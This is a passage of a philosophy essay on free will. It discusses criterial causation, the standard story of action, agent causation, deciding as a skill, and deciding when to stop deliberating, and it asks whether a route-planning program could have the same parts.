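Step 4 is easier to resist. A choice can lack a contrastive explanation and still have an explanation. If Kane's businesswoman stops to help, her compassion explains why, and if she goes to the meeting, her ambition does. Either way, she can say that she had good reasons and will stand by them. Determinism would supply the contrastive explanation, but only by tracing her choice to a past that she didn't control either. Tse therefore remarks that if the argument works at all, it works against everyone, including people who think free will is compatible with determinism.

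### Setting the conditions beforehand

Tse's own reply begins with how neurons respond to their inputs. A neuron fires when enough inputs arrive together, and the strengths of its synapses determine which combinations are enough. Suppose a neuron has three inputs with strengths 2, 2 and 1, and fires at a total of 4. It fires only if the first two inputs arrive together. If other neurons then raise the third strength to 2, any two inputs arriving together will make it fire. Tse argues that the brain makes such changes within milliseconds and so sets conditions that later, partly random inputs must meet. He calls this criterial causation.

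In his example, someone who has to name a female politician with red hair says "Angela Merkel", but might say "Margaret Thatcher" if we could replay the moment. The answer isn't determined, but it isn't purely random either, because it has to meet three conditions.

Tse applies the same idea to choices that shape a person's character. Someone disgusted by their own lack of integrity decides to make a New Year's resolution to improve it. They first think of "Be more punctual" and reject it as inadequate, then think of "Keep my word" and adopt it. This resembles a courier's search for a road that meets her aspiration level, except that the person here has set the standard in order to change who they are.

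Tse concedes that much depends on luck. The person sets what the resolution must achieve, but chance determines which adequate resolution comes up first, so the person is only partly responsible for it. If James's condition is "a street that leads home", it explains why he took one of the two streets rather than the road to the station, but the choice between the two streets is left to chance, much like picking a tin of soup.

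The thief is a harder case for Tse because the thief is torn between two conditions, "get some money" and "keep the promise". Once he adopts the second, stealing fails the test, but Tse still has to explain why he adopted it. Tse answers that we set our conditions because of the kind of agent we are, and that people can deliberately become a different kind of agent, as someone does by spending a year learning Chinese. He thinks tigers choose freely but can't change themselves in this way, which is why we don't hold them responsible. Tse's answer makes partial responsibility more plausible, but each step in a person's training still depends on an earlier character, and Levy can ask where that character came from.

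Criterial causation has a second purpose, which matters more for the four-step claim. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that if physical causes are sufficient for everything in a brain, there is nothing left for mental states to cause. Tse replies that in an indeterministic world the particles fix only a range of possible outcomes, so conditions carried by synapses can rule some out. Levy objected that a physical account can be complete without being deterministic. Levy seems right, because synapses are physical too, so a full physical calculation of the odds would already include them.

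Tse also quotes a better argument, from the philosopher Eddy Nahmias. Many different physical states can carry the same information. If swapping one such state for another would not change the result, but changing the information would, then the information makes the difference. The van turns left because its map shows a station beyond the bridge, and it would do so whichever memory chip stored the map. This argument also works in a deterministic world, so information can matter to a choice even if chance plays no part in it.

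### The agent who goes missing

Even a full explanation of why James took Divinity Avenue might leave out his own part in the choice. In what philosophers call the standard story of action, a desire and a belief cause an intention, which causes a movement. In "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), the philosopher David Velleman objected that nobody does anything in this story, because the person is only the place where these events happen. *Agency and Alienation* quotes his description of the problem as "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind".

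Velleman imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. As they talk, his remarks become sharper, and they part in anger. He later realises that old grievances had turned into a resolve to end the friendship, which had produced the remarks. His desires caused an intention, which caused what he said, as the standard story requires, but it seems that the resolve ended the friendship rather than Velleman himself. All four steps of the claim could likewise have taken place in him without his taking part.

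Velleman's solution is to find something in the mind that does the agent's job. That job is to stand back from competing motives, consider which of them provide good reasons, and take a side. Velleman assigns it to a further motive, the desire to act in accordance with reasons, which adds its strength to whichever motive seems to provide the best reasons. The agent can't disown this desire as he might disown a grudge, because rejecting it for a reason would mean acting on it. The desire played no part in the quarrel, which is why the outburst didn't seem fully his.

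This explains the quarrel well, but it explains James's choice of street less well. Shepherd (2014), in *Deciding as Intentional Action*, points out that a desire to do what is best gives no guidance about what is best. The agent has to work that out by deliberating, which can change her preferences. If the reasons for the two streets are equally good, the desire to act for reasons supports both equally.

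### Could the agent be a cause?

Some philosophers think that no arrangement of motives could amount to an agent. On their view, James himself causes his decision, and his causing it can't be reduced to events in him causing it. According to *Agents and Their Actions*, the deepest division over the nature of agency is between these agent-causalists and philosophers who explain agency through causal relations between events. *Agent causation* defends the agent-causal side by treating causation by agents and causation by events as forms of one basic idea, causal production, and argues that the view is compatible with explaining actions by reasons.

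Agent causation answers the authorship question directly, but the philosopher C. D. Broad raised a problem about timing. James was there all evening, so his existence can't explain why the decision came when it did. A change in him could explain it, but a change is an event, and the theory was supposed to trace the decision to something other than an event. An agent-causalist can reply that events give James the occasion to decide, but James himself causes the decision.

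The replays are also a problem for the agent-causalist. James causes one decision on the 17th replay and the other on the 18th, although he is the same man with the same powers and reasons, so calling him the cause doesn't explain why the decisions differ. The agent-causalist can reply that causing the decision is all the control anyone could want, but this gives someone who doubts that James had control no further reason to believe he did.

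Derk Pereboom, who doubts that we have free will, raised a problem for the idea that agents are a separate source of choices. Suppose the laws of physics give each street a probability of 0.5. Out of 10,000 such choices, we should expect about 5,000 for each street, usually to within 100. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the agents' choices always matched these odds, and if they didn't, the physics would be wrong.

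*Agency and Alienation* also rejects the standard story, but on different grounds. It holds that we need to recognise the agent's place in the world she inhabits, instead of looking for her among the workings of the mind. On this approach, Velleman was looking in the wrong place, and a better description of the processes in James's head wouldn't help.

### Deciding as a skill

Shepherd keeps the explanation inside the mind, but asks the narrower question of how anyone controls what they decide at the moment of deciding. An intention normally guides an action by specifying what would count as success. With six seconds left in a basketball final, Magic Johnson had an open shot and had to decide whether to take it. His intention to decide couldn't specify what to decide. Galen Strawson concluded that most decisions are a kind of rational reflex that feels like action but isn't.

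Shepherd disagrees, and compares deliberating to dancing. In an example he takes from Randolph Clarke, Sue is dancing freely and swivels her hips at a certain point in the music. She didn't plan the swivel, but it is still intentional, because her intention to dance and her attention to the music guide a set of movements she has mastered. In Shepherd's view, people have also mastered mental operations such as imagining, comparing and forming an intention. While James deliberates, he attends to the plan of taking Divinity Avenue and recognises that it is time to settle on it. His general intention to decide then produces the specific intention to go that way, which takes its content from the plan.

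This account also covers ties. Someone who sees that two options are equally good can attend to one and treat the fact that it doesn't matter which they choose as a sign to go ahead with it. Since James's reasons are balanced, his attention then determines which street he takes. But the account doesn't explain why he was attending to Divinity Avenue rather than Oxford Street at that moment. If that was chance, the luck argument applies to his attention.

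Shepherd cites experiments in which people learned to control features of their own brain activity once they could see or hear a measure of it. He argues that they couldn't have done this unless controlling thought and controlling movement shared mechanisms. The experiments make his comparison with dancing more plausible, but they didn't test how people form intentions.

### Deciding to stop thinking

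A proposal from 2023 gives the agent a smaller task. It distinguishes two evaluations in a difficult choice. One compares the options, here the two streets. The other weighs the value of becoming less uncertain against the drawbacks of thinking longer, and determines when to stop. The agent then performs an intentional act whose aim is something like "settle this now, although I'm still unsure", rather than "choose Divinity Avenue". This avoids the puzzle of how deciding could be intentional if someone who already intended to decide on Divinity Avenue would have nothing left to decide.

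The proposal also explains why hard choices feel like hard work. The agent still wants more certainty and has to resist that wish in order to stop deliberating. In 1978, Dennett described a similar experience, in which a person thinks "That's enough", knowing that she could consider the matter further and might be wrong, but accepts responsibility anyway. He thought such decisions about deliberation might contribute more to our sense of free will than the final choice does.

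In one experiment, macaques earned food tokens by judging whether a pattern on a screen was dense or sparse, and lost all their tokens if they made a mistake. They could cash in their tokens instead of answering. When they answered, they were right 82 per cent of the time with one token at risk and 98 per cent with seven, because they cashed in more often when they were unsure and had more to lose. This suggests that they kept track of their own uncertainty and acted on it. The experiment doesn't show that people end deliberation by an intentional act, because deliberation could also end when the threshold for deciding falls automatically with time.

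Stopping deliberation doesn't aim at either option, but its timing can affect which one James chooses, so the proposal is only partly right that stopping favours neither. Suppose his preference wavers, so that he leans towards Divinity Avenue at nine o'clock and towards Oxford Street a minute later. If he stops deliberating at nine because he is getting cold, the cold determines which street he takes, although it was no reason to prefer that street. By controlling when he decides, he also controls what he decides, but he can't use this control to aim at a particular street.

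### Could a program have all these parts?

A programmer could add most of these mechanisms to the van's look-ahead program. The program could draw considerations partly at random, test candidates against conditions it had set earlier, and strengthen whichever motives the best reasons supported. It could have an attention system that supplied the content of its decisions, and a rule that ended deliberation when further calculation was no longer worthwhile. It could also settle Kane's torn decisions by letting two routines compete until noise determined which one won.

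These additions would fill gaps in the four-step claim, which doesn't explain where options come from or when comparison should end. They would also let a defender of the claim distinguish cases that the four steps treat alike. A man who weighs up a friendship and ends it has used his capacity to assess his own motives, while Velleman in the quarrel has not. Using that capacity seems to be at least part of what people mean when they call a choice someone's own.

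Agent-causalists would say that the program still lacked an agent, however many parts it had, because they don't think an agent is a part or a set of parts. *Agency and Alienation* would also reject the search for an agent inside the program. A defender of the program could ask what such an agent would do that the program doesn't. James had already granted that if pure chance settled other people's choices, their world would look to him exactly like his own. He thought only the person choosing could notice the difference, because to that person decisions are "altogether peculiar psychic facts".

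If the 2023 proposal is right, though, at least one of those facts, the feeling of effort, comes from comparing the downsides of stopping with those of going on. The feeling would then not be evidence that something other than information processing had made the choice.
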